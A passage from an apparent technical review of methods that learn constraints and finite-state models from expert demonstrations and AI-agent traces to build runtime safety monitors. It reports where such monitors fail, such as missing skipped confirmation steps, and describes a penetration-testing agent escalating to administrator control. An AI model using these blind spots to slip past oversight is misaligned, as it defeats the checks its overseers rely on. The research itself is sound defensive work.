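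Wallace's tree could catch some of these faults. It would register a skipped check as an omission, provided the trace recorded real tool calls and not the agent's own account of them. Some agents passed a tool a placeholder, such as "your Google Maps API key", instead of a real value. A model that stores permitted values would reject this. But an agent that misreads a web page and then carries out the usual steps in the usual order, with permitted values, would pass.

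## Learning numerical limits and forbidden states

Wallace's tree mainly describes which steps an expert takes and in what order. Other methods learn numerical limits, such as a minimum altitude, or states that an agent must avoid. These methods also learn from correct behaviour alone, which makes it hard to tell what the expert was avoiding. A state the expert never enters may be forbidden, or the expert may have had no reason to go there. For example, a driver who never crosses a field may be obeying a sign, or may not need to get to the other side.

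Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if a program may forbid any combination of states and actions, it always fits the recordings best by forbidding everything the expert didn't do. A checker built this way would flag all new behaviour, even if it was harmless. To avoid this, the program needs an assumption about what the expert was trying to achieve. If the driver wanted to reach the far side of the field quickly but went around it, the detour suggests that crossing was forbidden.

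### Altitude limits from one expert trace

Kuter, Levine and colleagues (2007), in *Learning Constraints via Demonstration for Safe Planning*, describe a program that learns limits for military airspace planning. Each mission needs a block of air for a certain period, and an airspace manager moves the blocks that overlap. The program stores a limit as $(c, p, lb, ub)$, where $c$ is an object such as the airspace F4, $p$ is a property such as its minimum altitude, and $lb$ and $ub$ are the lowest and highest permitted values. Whenever the expert sets a value in the trace, the program does one of the following:

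- If it has no limits for that property yet, it sets both to the new value.
- If the value is below the lower limit, it lowers that limit to match.
- If the value is above the upper limit, it raises that limit to match.

In one example, the expert sets F4's minimum altitude to 34,000 feet, so the lower and upper limits both become 34,000. The expert later sets it to 25,000, and the lower limit drops to 25,000. As with the parameter ranges in Wallace's tree, limits learned from a few examples are usually too tight. The program also accepts every value in the trace, including any the manager tried and then abandoned as unsafe.

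Tight limits were a serious problem here because DARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the work, allowed only one training example. *Learning and Verification of Safety Parameters for Airspace Deconfliction* (Rebguns, Green and colleagues, 2009) describes the later version, the Safety Constraint Learner/Checker, which learns from a single trace by a human expert. An engineer supplies templates, such as "this airspace has a maximum altitude", and the program fills in the numbers. Other templates apply to all airspaces with the same shape or mission, or to the distance between two airspaces. The learned limits apply only to the mission in question, since an expert might set a lower maximum altitude where the enemy has surface-to-air missiles.

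Because there is so little data, this version assigns a probability to each possible value of a limit. It assumes that the expert always stays within the safe band and has no preference among the altitudes in it. If the expert repeatedly chooses altitudes well below 50,000 feet, a limit of 50,000 feet becomes less likely, because an expert free to fly that high would probably have done so at some point.

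Kuter and colleagues describe a type of airspace whose true limits are 25,000 and 40,000 feet, and give five altitudes the expert chose in it: 31,847, 36,431, 25,278, 37,321 and 31,671. For simplicity, suppose we already know the lower limit. The expert then chooses from a band 15,000 feet wide if the upper limit is 40,000, or 25,000 feet wide if it is 50,000. Each altitude is therefore 5/3 times as likely if the limit is 40,000, and all five together are $(5/3)^5$, or about 13, times as likely. An upper limit of 36,000 is impossible, because two of the altitudes are higher.

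If every upper limit seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true limit lies below some altitude $z$ is

$$P(ub < z) = 1 - \left(\frac{M - 25{,}000}{z - 25{,}000}\right)^{n-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of altitudes seen, $M$ is the highest of them and $z$ is at least $M$. An engineer can choose how much risk to take of setting the limit too high:

| Accepted risk that the learned limit is too high | Learned upper limit |
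|---|---|
| 0% | 37,321 feet |
| 5% | 37,480 feet |
| 50% | 39,652 feet |

When the accepted risk is zero, the program uses the highest altitude seen as the limit, as the simple version does. Accepting more risk reduces false alarms at the edge of the range but makes missed errors more likely.

These probabilities depend on the assumption that the expert has no preference within the band. Rebguns and colleagues acknowledge that a real manager places airspaces to suit the mission and the other airspaces. Kuter and colleagues note that experts prefer to move an airspace as little as possible. If the airspaces start near 30,000 feet, small moves will keep them there, and the program will wrongly infer a safety limit from the manager's reluctance to move them.

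### Checking other planners' proposals

The learner and checker were part of GILA, a system in which three planning programs each propose solutions to parts of a problem. The planners learn from the same expert trace and can use the learned limits as they plan. But their partial plans can conflict once GILA merges them, so the checker applies the merged plan to a copy of the airspace and reports any violations. The planners then try again.

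Since the program is unsure of each limit, the checker calculates an expected degree of violation. For a proposed minimum altitude $v$, this is

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\max(0,\ x - v)$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability that the true lower limit is $x$. Suppose a plan sets F4's minimum altitude to 34,000 feet. The program gives a probability of 0.125 to a lower limit of 36,000, and the other possible limits are below 34,000. The expected violation is $0.125 \times 2{,}000 = 250$ feet, which the checker converts to 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1. GILA discards partial plans that score above a threshold chosen by human experts.

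When several limits must all hold, the checker averages their violations. A plan that breaks one of ten limits by 5,000 feet therefore has the same score, before conversion to the 0-to-1 scale, as a plan that breaks all ten by 500 feet, although the first may be much more dangerous.

In a DARPA test, GILA averaged 92% for the quality of its solutions, and twelve human novices averaged 90.6%. To find out how much the learned limits contributed, Rebguns and colleagues ran GILA with and without the learner and checker on five test cases built from three scenarios. They compared the airspaces it moved with those the expert moved:

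| | With learned limits | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Moved by both GILA and the expert | 30 | 27 |
| Moved only by GILA | 18 | 20 |
| Moved only by the expert | 22 | 25 |
| Agreement (first row divided by the total) | 0.429 | 0.375 |

When a match also required the same kind of move, such as a change of altitude, agreement was 0.293 with the limits and 0.265 without them. This is weak evidence because the first difference comes from only three more matching moves. Agreement with the expert is also an indirect measure of safety, since an airspace problem can have several good solutions. The experiments did not measure how often the checker rejected safe plans or accepted unsafe ones.

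### Finding the prohibition that best explains a detour

Scobee and Sastry's method uses an explicit statement of the expert's aim. It starts from a nominal model, which describes the environment without the unknown prohibitions and gives each route a reward. For example, a general model of driving might include speeds up to 500 km/h, although a particular road has a limit of 100. The method assumes that the expert prefers routes with higher rewards but doesn't always choose the best one. The probability of a route $\xi$ with reward $R(\xi)$ is

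$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all possible routes. Forbidding a state removes every route through it, which makes $Z$ smaller and the remaining routes more probable. The recordings are therefore most probable under the prohibition that removes the most probability without removing any route the expert took.

Consider an expert who has to get from a1 to a3 on this grid:

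```
c1   c2   c3
b1   b2   b3
a1   a2   a3
```

The expert can move up, down, left or right, and each move costs 1. The direct route through a2 takes two moves, but the expert takes four, through b1, b2 and b3. If we ignore routes that visit a cell twice, there are eleven possible routes and $Z$ is 0.203. The direct route has a probability of $e^{-2}/0.203$, or 67%, and the expert's route has a probability of $e^{-4}/0.203$, or 9%. The expert never entered a2 or the top row, so the program can consider forbidding any of those four cells:

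| Forbidden cell | Probability removed | New probability of the expert's route |
|---|---|---|
| a2 | 87% | 71% |
| c2 | 6% | 10% |
| c1 or c3 | 4% | 9% |

The program first forbids a2. A ban on the top row would explain the detour poorly, because an expert who wanted a short route would rarely go there anyway.

The program then keeps adding prohibitions until the best remaining one would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. It measures fit by KL divergence, the gap between the routes the model predicts and the recorded ones. If the expert always takes the same route, the divergence is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that route. Forbidding a2 reduces the divergence from 2.41 to 0.34. Forbidding c2 as well would leave only the expert's route and reduce it to 0. The program would stop after a2 with a threshold of 0.5, but with the threshold of 0.1 that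 Scobee and Sastry used in their experiments, it would also forbid c2, even if entering that cell is allowed but useless.

The result also depends on the assumed penalty for each move. If the penalty is 3 instead of 1, an expert who can't use a2 has a probability of more than 99% of taking the middle row under the model. Forbidding c2 then improves the fit by less than 0.01, so the program stops after forbidding a2, even with the lower threshold. An engineer therefore has to know the size of the expert's reward as well as the expert's aim.

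Adding one prohibition at a time avoids comparing every possible combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra cell. Scobee and Sastry prove that the chosen set always removes at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

They tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It found prohibitions that affected the route but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never make that move. In another test, they learned the reward from walks without an obstacle on the floor, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around one. The method detected an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's cells and marked three cells wrongly. The method can learn a prohibition only if every demonstration obeys it, so if even one volunteer had stepped on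 part of the obstacle, the method would have missed that part.

### Which forbidden states safe behaviour can reveal

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019) makes a stronger assumption, that the expert takes the lowest-cost permitted route or comes within a known margin of it. Any lower-cost route that obeys the known rules must then contain at least one forbidden state. On the 3-by-3 grid, the direct route has a lower cost than the expert's, and a2 is the only cell on it that the expert never entered, so a2 must be forbidden. Every route through the top row has a higher cost than the expert's, so we can't infer whether those cells are forbidden.

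On larger problems, their program samples cheaper routes at random. It then looks for sets of forbidden cells that include at least one cell from each cheaper route and none that the expert visited. A cell is certainly forbidden only if it belongs to every such set. They illustrate this on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, where there are $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible sets to begin with:

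| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the expert's routes | Sets that also explain why the expert avoided cheaper routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

More demonstrations could not narrow down the last three sets. They differ only in two cells, and no task on this grid has a better route that passes through only one of those cells.

Chou and colleagues also prove a general limit. If the system moves at most a distance $\Delta x$ in one step, safe demonstrations can prove that a state is forbidden only if it lies within $\Delta x$ of the edge of the forbidden region. For example, suppose someone walks around a lake. Any shortcut across the middle would also go through water near the shore, so a ban on only the water near the shore would explain the detour. The demonstrations therefore can't show that the middle is forbidden.

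A checker may only need to know the edge of the forbidden region, since an agent that starts outside has to cross it to get in. But the checker would miss an agent that starts inside, and it could miss one that jumps over the strip by moving further in one step than the expert. Engineers can learn more if they know the region's shape. If it's a rectangle, for example, proving that two opposite corners are forbidden shows that everything between them is too.

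Assuming that the expert takes the best permitted route is risky with people, who often take slightly longer routes for no particular reason. A program that fully trusted this assumption would conclude that the shorter route was forbidden, and a checker using the result would raise false alarms. When Chou and colleagues used human driving in a simulator, they treated a better path as certainly forbidden only if the quantity being minimised was at least 10% lower than on the driver's path. They gave paths with smaller reductions a lower probability of being forbidden.

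### States where failure is already inevitable

A learned prohibition may also differ slightly from the rule the expert had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who avoids hitting trees. To do that, the driver must also avoid every state from which a crash is inevitable, such as being just in front of a tree at high speed. The set of all such states is called a backward reachable tube. A driver told to stay out of this set would drive exactly like one told not to hit trees, so the recordings can't show which rule the driver was following. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a standard learning method recovers the tube rather than the smaller set of failure states.

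This helps a runtime check warn before the crash rather than during it. But the set depends on the vehicle. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a tree and has no room to steer. If its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres to stop. A lorry that slows by only 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres from the same speed. At 30 metres from the tree, a check learned from the car would accept the lorry even though it can no longer stop in time, and a check learned from the lorry would raise a false alarm about the car.

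### Drawing boxes around the expert's behaviour

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, learn from the expert's behaviour first and consider the reward later. They use a one-class decision tree, which learns what one kind of example looks like, here the expert's states and actions. At each branch, the learning program picks a feature, such as speed, and finds the ranges where the expert's values cluster. It repeats this within each range until it has enclosed the behaviour in a set of boxes. Everything outside the boxes counts as forbidden.

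In their navigation example, an agent travels from $(0.1, 0.1)$ to $(0.9, 0.9)$. The expert's routes fit in two boxes, one with $x$ from 0.1 to 0.7 and $y$ from 0.1 to 0.3, and the other with $x$ from 0.7 to 0.9 and $y$ from 0.1 to 0.9. The first version of the rules forbids everything else, including areas the expert had no reason to visit.

To remove needless rules, Baert and colleagues train an agent to earn rewards and count how often it breaks each rule. If the agent often breaks a rule, breaking it probably pays, so the expert must have had some other reason not to. They keep those rules and drop the ones that the agent almost never breaks. In the example, only one remains:

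$$0.1 < x < 0.7 \ \text{ and } \ y > 0.3$$

The method therefore also relies on an assumption about the expert's aim, but only to choose between rules it has already learned.

A person can read the rules and spot some of the mistakes. Baert and colleagues applied the method to recordings of traffic on German motorways. The pruned rules sensibly required a gap of about 19 metres to the car in front, but they also forbade driving slower than 20.67 metres per second (about 74 km/h). A checker using that rule would flag a car that slowed down for a traffic jam. Another rule made the agent move into the lane to its left under certain conditions, and the researchers questioned whether this was desirable.

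Rules learned from one task can also be too strict for another. In simulations, a robot that had to reach a goal earned an average reward of 13.9 with rules learned from that task, and 0.5 with rules learned from a box-pushing task. The box-pushing rules reduced the average safety cost from 27.9 to 4.5, but mostly by preventing the robot from reaching its goal. The rules also became stricter as the tree grew deeper, because its boxes followed the recorded behaviour more closely.

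The same researchers tested how mistakes in the recordings affect a related method. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, train a program on the expert's states so that it can recognise unusual ones. They then look for states that a reward-seeking agent visits but the expert rarely does, and learn a logical rule that separates the two groups. They measured the overlap between the learned region and the true forbidden region, where 1 is a perfect match:

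| Demonstrations that ignore the prohibition | Overlap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.40 |

The method therefore tolerates mistakes better than Wallace's tree does, but like any method that discounts rare events, it may reject correct behaviour that is rare. The test used one simple navigation task, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the method could tolerate in a harder task.

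### Norms with exceptions

Some prohibitions have exceptions, so one correct violation shouldn't cause a program to discard the whole rule. Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, present SYMPLEX, a system that learns social norms and can add exceptions later. It repeats three steps:

1. A learning agent finds an action that looks best for its goal but that the expert never took in that situation.
2. A second program generalises from such actions to a readable logical rule. For example, it may conclude that any move that takes the car off the road is invalid. A person can reject the rule or suggest a better one.
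3. The system penalises the agent for breaking the rule, giving newer rules larger penalties, and the agent learns again.

In a traffic simulation, SYMPLEX learned to stay on the road and not to enter a junction on a red light. Deane and Ray then added demonstrations in which the expert left the road to avoid a pothole. The system learned a new rule against driving into the pothole and gave it a larger penalty than the rule against leaving the road. The agent could then leave the road briefly, incur the smaller penalty and continue to its goal. It would have been stuck if both rules had been absolute.

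A checker would need the same ranking. If it treated both rules as absolute, it would block the car from either driving into the pothole or going around it. It would have to allow an action that breaks a weaker rule when every alternative breaks a stronger one. Deane and Ray describe this one case and report no performance figures, so it's unclear how well the system would learn the right order for a larger set of norms.

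### Relaxing the assumptions about the expert

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning methods infer prohibitions from an expert's choices and use them to train an agent. Many need the agent to explore while it learns, so it may break the rules it's trying to discover. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) note in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* that even ICSDICE, the main earlier method without exploration, needs recordings from agents that may have broken the rules.

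Their own method, CF-KKT, uses only safe demonstrations and a known reward. It first learns from the recordings how the system moves. It then draws on the KKT conditions, a standard set of mathematical conditions for the best solution under constraints. If $c \le 0$ means that a state and action are permitted, these conditions include

$$\lambda \ge 0, \qquad c \le 0, \qquad \lambda c = 0$$

$\lambda$ measures how strongly the constraint restricts the expert. If the expert could get more reward by changing its behaviour slightly but doesn't, $\lambda$ must be positive. The last condition then requires $c = 0$, so the expert must be exactly at the limit. CF-KKT also simulates nearby behaviour that would get more reward than the expert's and treats it as evidence of what is forbidden, much as Chou and colleagues do with paths that score better than the expert's. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) uses the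 same inference for robots that take instructions in ordinary language.

Zhang and colleagues report that, on simulated robot tasks, CF-KKT produced safer behaviour from less data than earlier methods that learn without exploration. But the simulated alternatives are only as accurate as the learned model of motion. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot could take a faster path, CF-KKT may treat that path as forbidden when it was impossible.

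CF-KKT's main version assumes that the expert's reward is known, and many methods assume that all the experts want the same thing. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) drops both assumptions. It groups experts by their behaviour and learns a separate set of preferences for each group, along with prohibitions that apply to everyone. For example, if some drivers prefer speed and others comfort, a route should count as forbidden only if both groups avoid it even when it would suit their preferences better.

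Another option is to choose more informative demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) uses the model's current estimate of the forbidden region to choose the start and goal of the next demonstration. With a seven-jointed robot arm, this marked fewer permitted states as forbidden, and fewer forbidden states as permitted, than choosing at random. Similarly, an airspace manager could be given a case that tests whether 45,000 feet is too high, instead of another one near 30,000.

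### Training an agent and checking one

Many of these methods learn prohibitions in order to train an agent. For example, *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) trains a policy to follow the constraints shown in expert demonstrations. The resulting agent may obey them most of the time, but no separate check stops it from violating them.

*CarryOn* (2026) shows how large this gap can be. A robot controlled by the model π0.5 still made unsafe contact in 52.6% of episodes after the model had received extra training on 19,664 safe demonstrations. The paper also tests a shield, a separate program that checks the robot's movements for unsafe contact. With another control model, OpenVLA-OFT, violations occurred in 17.2% of episodes under the shield, compared with 42.0% under a competing safety method. The robot finished its task without a violation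 in 14.8% of episodes under the shield, only slightly more than the 12.3% under the other method. The shield uses geometry, not limits learned from experts, so these results support having a separate check but don't show that a learned one would work as well.

A set of prohibitions that works for training may not work for checking. Scobee and Sastry's method missed the ban on diagonal moves. This would matter little when training an agent on the same reward, because the agent would have no reason to make those moves. But a faulty agent might make them, perhaps because it is pursuing the wrong goal, and the checker would miss the error. Baert and colleagues drop rules that a reward-seeking agent rarely breaks, which creates the same problem. An engineer building a checker might keep those rules and accept more false alarms, or ask an expert which ones are real.

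The same prohibitions can serve both purposes, as they did in GILA. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) also describes a method with a use beyond training. The method learns to distinguish the states an expert visits from those a learning agent visits, then builds a control barrier function from the result. A controller can use this function to keep a system within a safe region while it operates.

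## Models learned from the traces of language-model agents

Several research groups have learned finite-state models from the traces of language-model agents. These models list the states an agent can be in and the steps between them. Most of the traces are agents' own runs, including failed ones, so identifying wrong behaviour requires outside information, such as a definition of danger or a record of which runs failed.

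### What positive examples leave open

E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that positive examples alone do not in general identify the language they come from. A language here is any set of strings, and a trace is a string if we write each step as a symbol. In Gold's model, a learner sees strings from the language one at a time and guesses the language after each one. Every string in the language eventually appears. The learner succeeds if it eventually reaches the right guess and never changes it.

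Suppose an agent does nothing but search, and the learner has to work out how many searches a run may contain. The limit may be one search or any larger number, or there may be no limit. The learner could always guess that the longest run so far is the limit. This works if there is a limit, but otherwise the learner will keep changing its guess forever. If the learner instead concludes at some point that there is no limit, it will be wrong about an agent whose limit equals the longest run so far, and no later run will correct it. A run marked as wrong because it had too many searches would show that a limit exists, but positive examples never include such a run.

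Johnson (2004) notes that scholars disagree about what Gold's theorem shows, particularly in debates over how children learn to speak. For traces, the theorem means that a learner must rule out some possibilities in advance. It can do this by assuming that the permitted next steps depend only on the last activity. With $n$ activities, there are then at most $n^2+n$ possible steps, because any activity might begin a run and any might follow any activity, including itself. A learner that allows only the steps it has seen will have the right model once every permitted step has appeared.

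This restriction makes some standards impossible to express. A model that depends only on the last activity can forbid a second search or allow any number of searches, but it can't set a limit of three. If the true limit is three, the learned model will have no limit and will miss every run with more than three searches. The bound on the number of traces for Wallace's goal tree also depended on restricting the possible models, and the tree can't count searches either.

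### Merging states by their last activity

Cho and colleagues use this restriction to build a model in four steps:

1. They turn each message into an activity. If the message calls a tool, the activity is the tool's name. Otherwise, their program looks for an action tag or a command, and if it finds neither, it uses the sender's role and the type of content.
2. They put all the traces into a prefix tree, where traces that begin the same way share a path until they differ.
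3. They merge all the nodes that the same activity leads to.
4. They drop any step that occurs only once in the whole collection, unless it is the only way to continue.

In their example, a coding agent receives a user's request, searches the code, edits it, searches again and then executes it. The prefix tree has two search nodes, and the third step merges them:

```
Prefix tree     start → user → search → edit → search → execute

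Merged model    start  → user
                user   → search
                search → edit or execute
                edit   → search
```

The model now accepts a run that goes straight from the first search to execution. It also accepts any number of rounds of searching and editing. It rejects a run that edits immediately after the user's request, because no trace contains that step. (The two steps that leave the search state would have to recur in other traces to be safe from the fourth step.)

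The model lets an agent stop in any state, so it can't require the agent to finish anything. It also can't enforce an order between activities that aren't next to each other. Suppose a retail agent always greets the customer, confirms their identity, sends another message and then looks up the order. The greeting and the later message share a state, so the model allows either confirmation or the look-up after each of them. An agent that looked up the order right after the greeting, without confirming the customer's identity, would pass. Wallace's tree stores the order of every pair of steps under a goal, so it would catch this error if confirmation and the look-up belonged to the same goal.

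### How many traces the merged model needs

Let $r$ be the number of steps in the model we would get from unlimited traces, and suppose each of them appears in a random trace with probability at least $p$. The chance that $N$ independent traces all lack a particular step is at most $(1-p)^N$, which is no more than $e^{-pN}$. The chance that any of the $r$ steps is missing is therefore at most $re^{-pN}$. To keep this below $\delta$, we need

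$$N \ge \frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

For the coding agent SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues set $r=51$, $p=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, which requires about 693 traces. They had 1,600 for training. They found that dependence between traces raises the number needed by about 11% on average.

The formula does not account for the method's fourth step, which drops steps seen only once. If we require every step to appear in at least two traces, the number of traces needed rises to about 920. Rare steps require many more traces. For steps that appear in only one run in a thousand, the original formula gives about 6,900. A correct emergency procedure may be that rare.

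### What the merged model rejects

Cho and colleagues tested the method on twelve public datasets from coding, web browsing, customer service and other work, each with 184 to 8,337 traces. The models had 7 to 43 states, one for each activity plus a starting state. On average, they accepted at least 99.7% of the steps in new traces from the same dataset.

Two older learning methods, RPNI and EDSM, show how learning can fail without a suitable restriction. Both normally use negative examples, but here they had only positive ones. RPNI could merge very few states in the time allowed. Its largest model, learned from telecom support runs, had 63,897 states and accepted only 49% of the steps in new traces. EDSM merged everything into a single state that accepted any sequence.

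The merged models were strict about order. On the eight real datasets with outcome labels, they rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled traces. But a faulty agent seldom shuffles all its steps, so the researchers also made small changes to real traces from seven datasets:

| Change to the trace | Share of changed traces rejected |
|---|---|
| Insert an activity | 90–100% |
| Swap two neighbouring activities | 93–100% |
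| Replace an activity | 77–100% |
| Delete an activity | 61–98% |

The models were worst at detecting missing activities. In the telecom data, 39% of the traces with a deleted activity still passed. This is a serious weakness in a checker, because skipping a confirmation is one of the more dangerous things an agent can do.

### Why fitting the model hardly predicts success

An unusual sequence can still be correct, so the researchers also tested whether failed runs fit the models less well than successful ones. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Using fit alone, the AUROC was about 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

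This is strong evidence against using such a model as a checker by itself. The models were learned from successful and failed runs together, so they accepted behaviour from both. Learning only from successful runs might not help. On τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, separate models of successful and failed runs had the same structure. The failing agents took the same steps as the successful ones, but with different frequencies.

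A single τ²-bench model also fitted the runs of four language models perfectly. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the structure more than the language model does. If so, the structure mostly records rules of the software that good and bad agents both have to follow, for example that a tool's result comes after a tool call.

Useful prediction came from adding statistics about each state and labels for each run's outcome. The statistics included how often a run visited a state, how long its messages were there and how many errors occurred. Others measured how surprising each step was. If an agent in state $q$ takes a step that has probability $P(a \mid q)$, the surprise is

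$$-\log_2 P(a \mid q)$$

A step that agents take half the time has a surprise of 1 bit, and one they take one time in 32 has a surprise of 5 bits. The researchers trained a classifier on these statistics and the outcome labels, then tested it on other runs. Its AUROC was 0.941 on the telecom tasks, 0.799 on SWE-agent, and 0.894 on ATBench, whose labels mark runs as safe or unsafe.

It's less clear how much the finite-state model itself contributed. In a comparison on SWE-agent that used a simpler classifier, the statistics for each state scored 0.813, while statistics taken directly from the sequence of activities scored 0.793. Only the per-state statistics included message lengths and errors, so even this small difference may not come from the model's structure.

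The warning signs also vary between tasks. Failed SWE-agent runs had about twice as many loops as successful ones (54.8 against 25.3). On the web-browsing benchmark WebArena, successful runs had more loops than failed ones (9.9 against 6.4). A rule that treats loops as a sign of trouble would therefore be useful for SWE-agent but harmful on WebArena.

Cho and colleagues built an early-stopping monitor from such rules. On SWE-agent, it flagged runs that looped too much or visited too few different states, on average 32% of the way through. It caught 95.5% of failures, and 85.9% of its flags were correct, which gives an F1 score of 0.904. But 84.3% of all runs failed, so a monitor that flagged every run would have scored 0.914.

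A stricter threshold on loops avoided false alarms in the test but caught only 11.3% of failures. On airline tasks, the monitor did better than flagging every run, but on retail tasks only 31% of its flags were correct, slightly worse than flagging runs at random.

### Letting a language model choose the activities

Tool names can describe an agent's actions poorly, especially if the agent does almost everything through a command line. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) use a language model to group commands and their results into broader categories. The model proposes categories for a set of runs, merges those with similar meanings, and then labels every step. Each label covers both the action and what it revealed, such as a check of the user's permissions that found a weakness.

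They then use an existing algorithm, Alergia, to learn a Markov chain, a finite-state model in which every step has a probability. Alergia starts from a prefix tree, as Cho and colleagues do, but merges nodes when similar things tend to follow them. This can separate two uses of the same action. In the earlier example, a pilot tunes the radio, calls the tower and sometimes tunes back. A call always follows the first tuning and never the second. With enough traces, Alergia would give the two tunings separate states, so the model could reject both a call made before any tuning and a second call to the tower.

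Lopez-Miguel and colleagues applied the method to an agent that tests computers for security weaknesses. They recorded 20 runs on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines and learned a chain for each machine. On one machine, an ordinary user could run any command as an administrator. After discovering this, the agent took control at its next step in 30% of cases and explored further first in the rest. A person can see this pattern in the chain without reading all 20 logs. The researchers reduced another machine's chain from 57 states to the 7 on the shortest paths to success, which showed that reading the command history was the crucial step.

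The chains were also used to guide smaller language models. A program tracked the agent's position in the chain and suggested one step at a time. A 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 23 of 60 runs with this help and 1 of 60 without it. An 8-billion-parameter model went from 3 successes to 17. The chains therefore contain enough of the original agent's strategy for another agent to follow.

Following a chain may help an agent succeed, but leaving it isn't necessarily an error, because the agent could have found a weakness that none of the 20 runs used. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave testing the chains as monitors to future work. Small samples could also lead Alergia to merge nodes that differ, because it merges two nodes unless it has enough data to show a difference.

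### Predicting whether an agent will reach an unsafe state

A model of what agents usually do is more useful for checking an agent when an expert has identified the dangerous states. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain from an agent's own runs and uses it to estimate the chance that the current run will stay safe. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than a set time while the stove is on. The expert chooses three true-or-false facts to record: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of these facts is a state, and the expert marks the one that breaks the rule as unsafe.

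The program counts how often the agent moves between states. To avoid treating a step as impossible just because it is missing from the traces, it adds a small amount to each count:

$$\hat P(s_j \mid s_i) = \frac{n_{ij} + \alpha}{n_i + k_i\alpha}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of moves from state $i$ to state $j$, $n_i$ is the total number of moves from state $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of next states the expert's rules allow from state $i$. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1. If the agent left a state eight times and always went to the same one of two permitted states, the program gives the other state a probability of $1/10$ instead of zero.

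The following invented figures show how the prediction works. Suppose a robot with the stove on has an 80% chance of turning it off and finishing, and a 20% chance of leaving the kitchen first. Once outside, it has a 50% chance of coming back in time. Let $x$ be the probability of staying safe while it is still in the kitchen. Then

$$x = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5x$$

so $x$ is about 0.89, and it falls to about 0.44 once the robot leaves. A monitor that acts when the probability is below 0.7 will wait until the robot goes out. One with a threshold of 0.9 will act while the robot is still in the kitchen, which gives more warning. But it will do so in every run, although 89% of them would have stayed safe.

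Wang and colleagues' driving tests show the same trade-off. They learned from 30 traces of a conventional self-driving system, rather than a language-model agent, in each of seven simulated scenarios. The monitor warned of every violation before it happened. The earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before a collision, with a threshold of 0.7. At that threshold, the monitor also flagged all the safe runs used to measure false alarms. It flagged 75% of them at 0.5 and none at 0.3.

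At 0.3, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios. The monitor can therefore warn well ahead without false alarms in some situations, but not in all.

For household tasks, they used an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an old model by 2026, and again learned from 30 traces per task. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt so that it could change its plan:

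| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent, 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe behaviour, but it also prevented most of the work. Warning the agent gave a much better balance between safety and task completion. With warnings, the agent completed almost as many tasks as when it was stopped at a threshold of 0.3, with about half as many unsafe runs.

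The estimates come from very little data. For household tasks, the researchers calculate that they would need between 530 and about 100,000 traces to be 95% confident that the predicted probability is within 0.1 of the true one. Even then, the guarantee wouldn't cover errors caused by a poor choice of facts. If the expert leaves out whether a pan is on the stove, the chain will have the same state for two very different situations.

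Cho and colleagues tested how much the expert's facts matter by reimplementing ProbGuard without them. They used each activity as a state and chose the unsafe states from outcome labels. On five datasets, this version's AUROC for predicting failure was between 0.53 and 0.72, compared with 0.70 to 0.94 for their own method. They tried 20 settings on each dataset and kept the best. The results suggest that the probabilities alone would not be enough, but this isn't a fair test of ProbGuard as designed because it removes the main source of safety knowledge.

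### Checking order first and meaning second

TraceAegis bases its standard of correct behaviour on runs that its developers consider normal. Liu and colleagues assume that a company may not have access to an agent's prompts or reasoning, so they use only the inputs, outputs and order of its tool calls. Their program learns a hierarchy of tools, then rules about when each path through that hierarchy makes sense.

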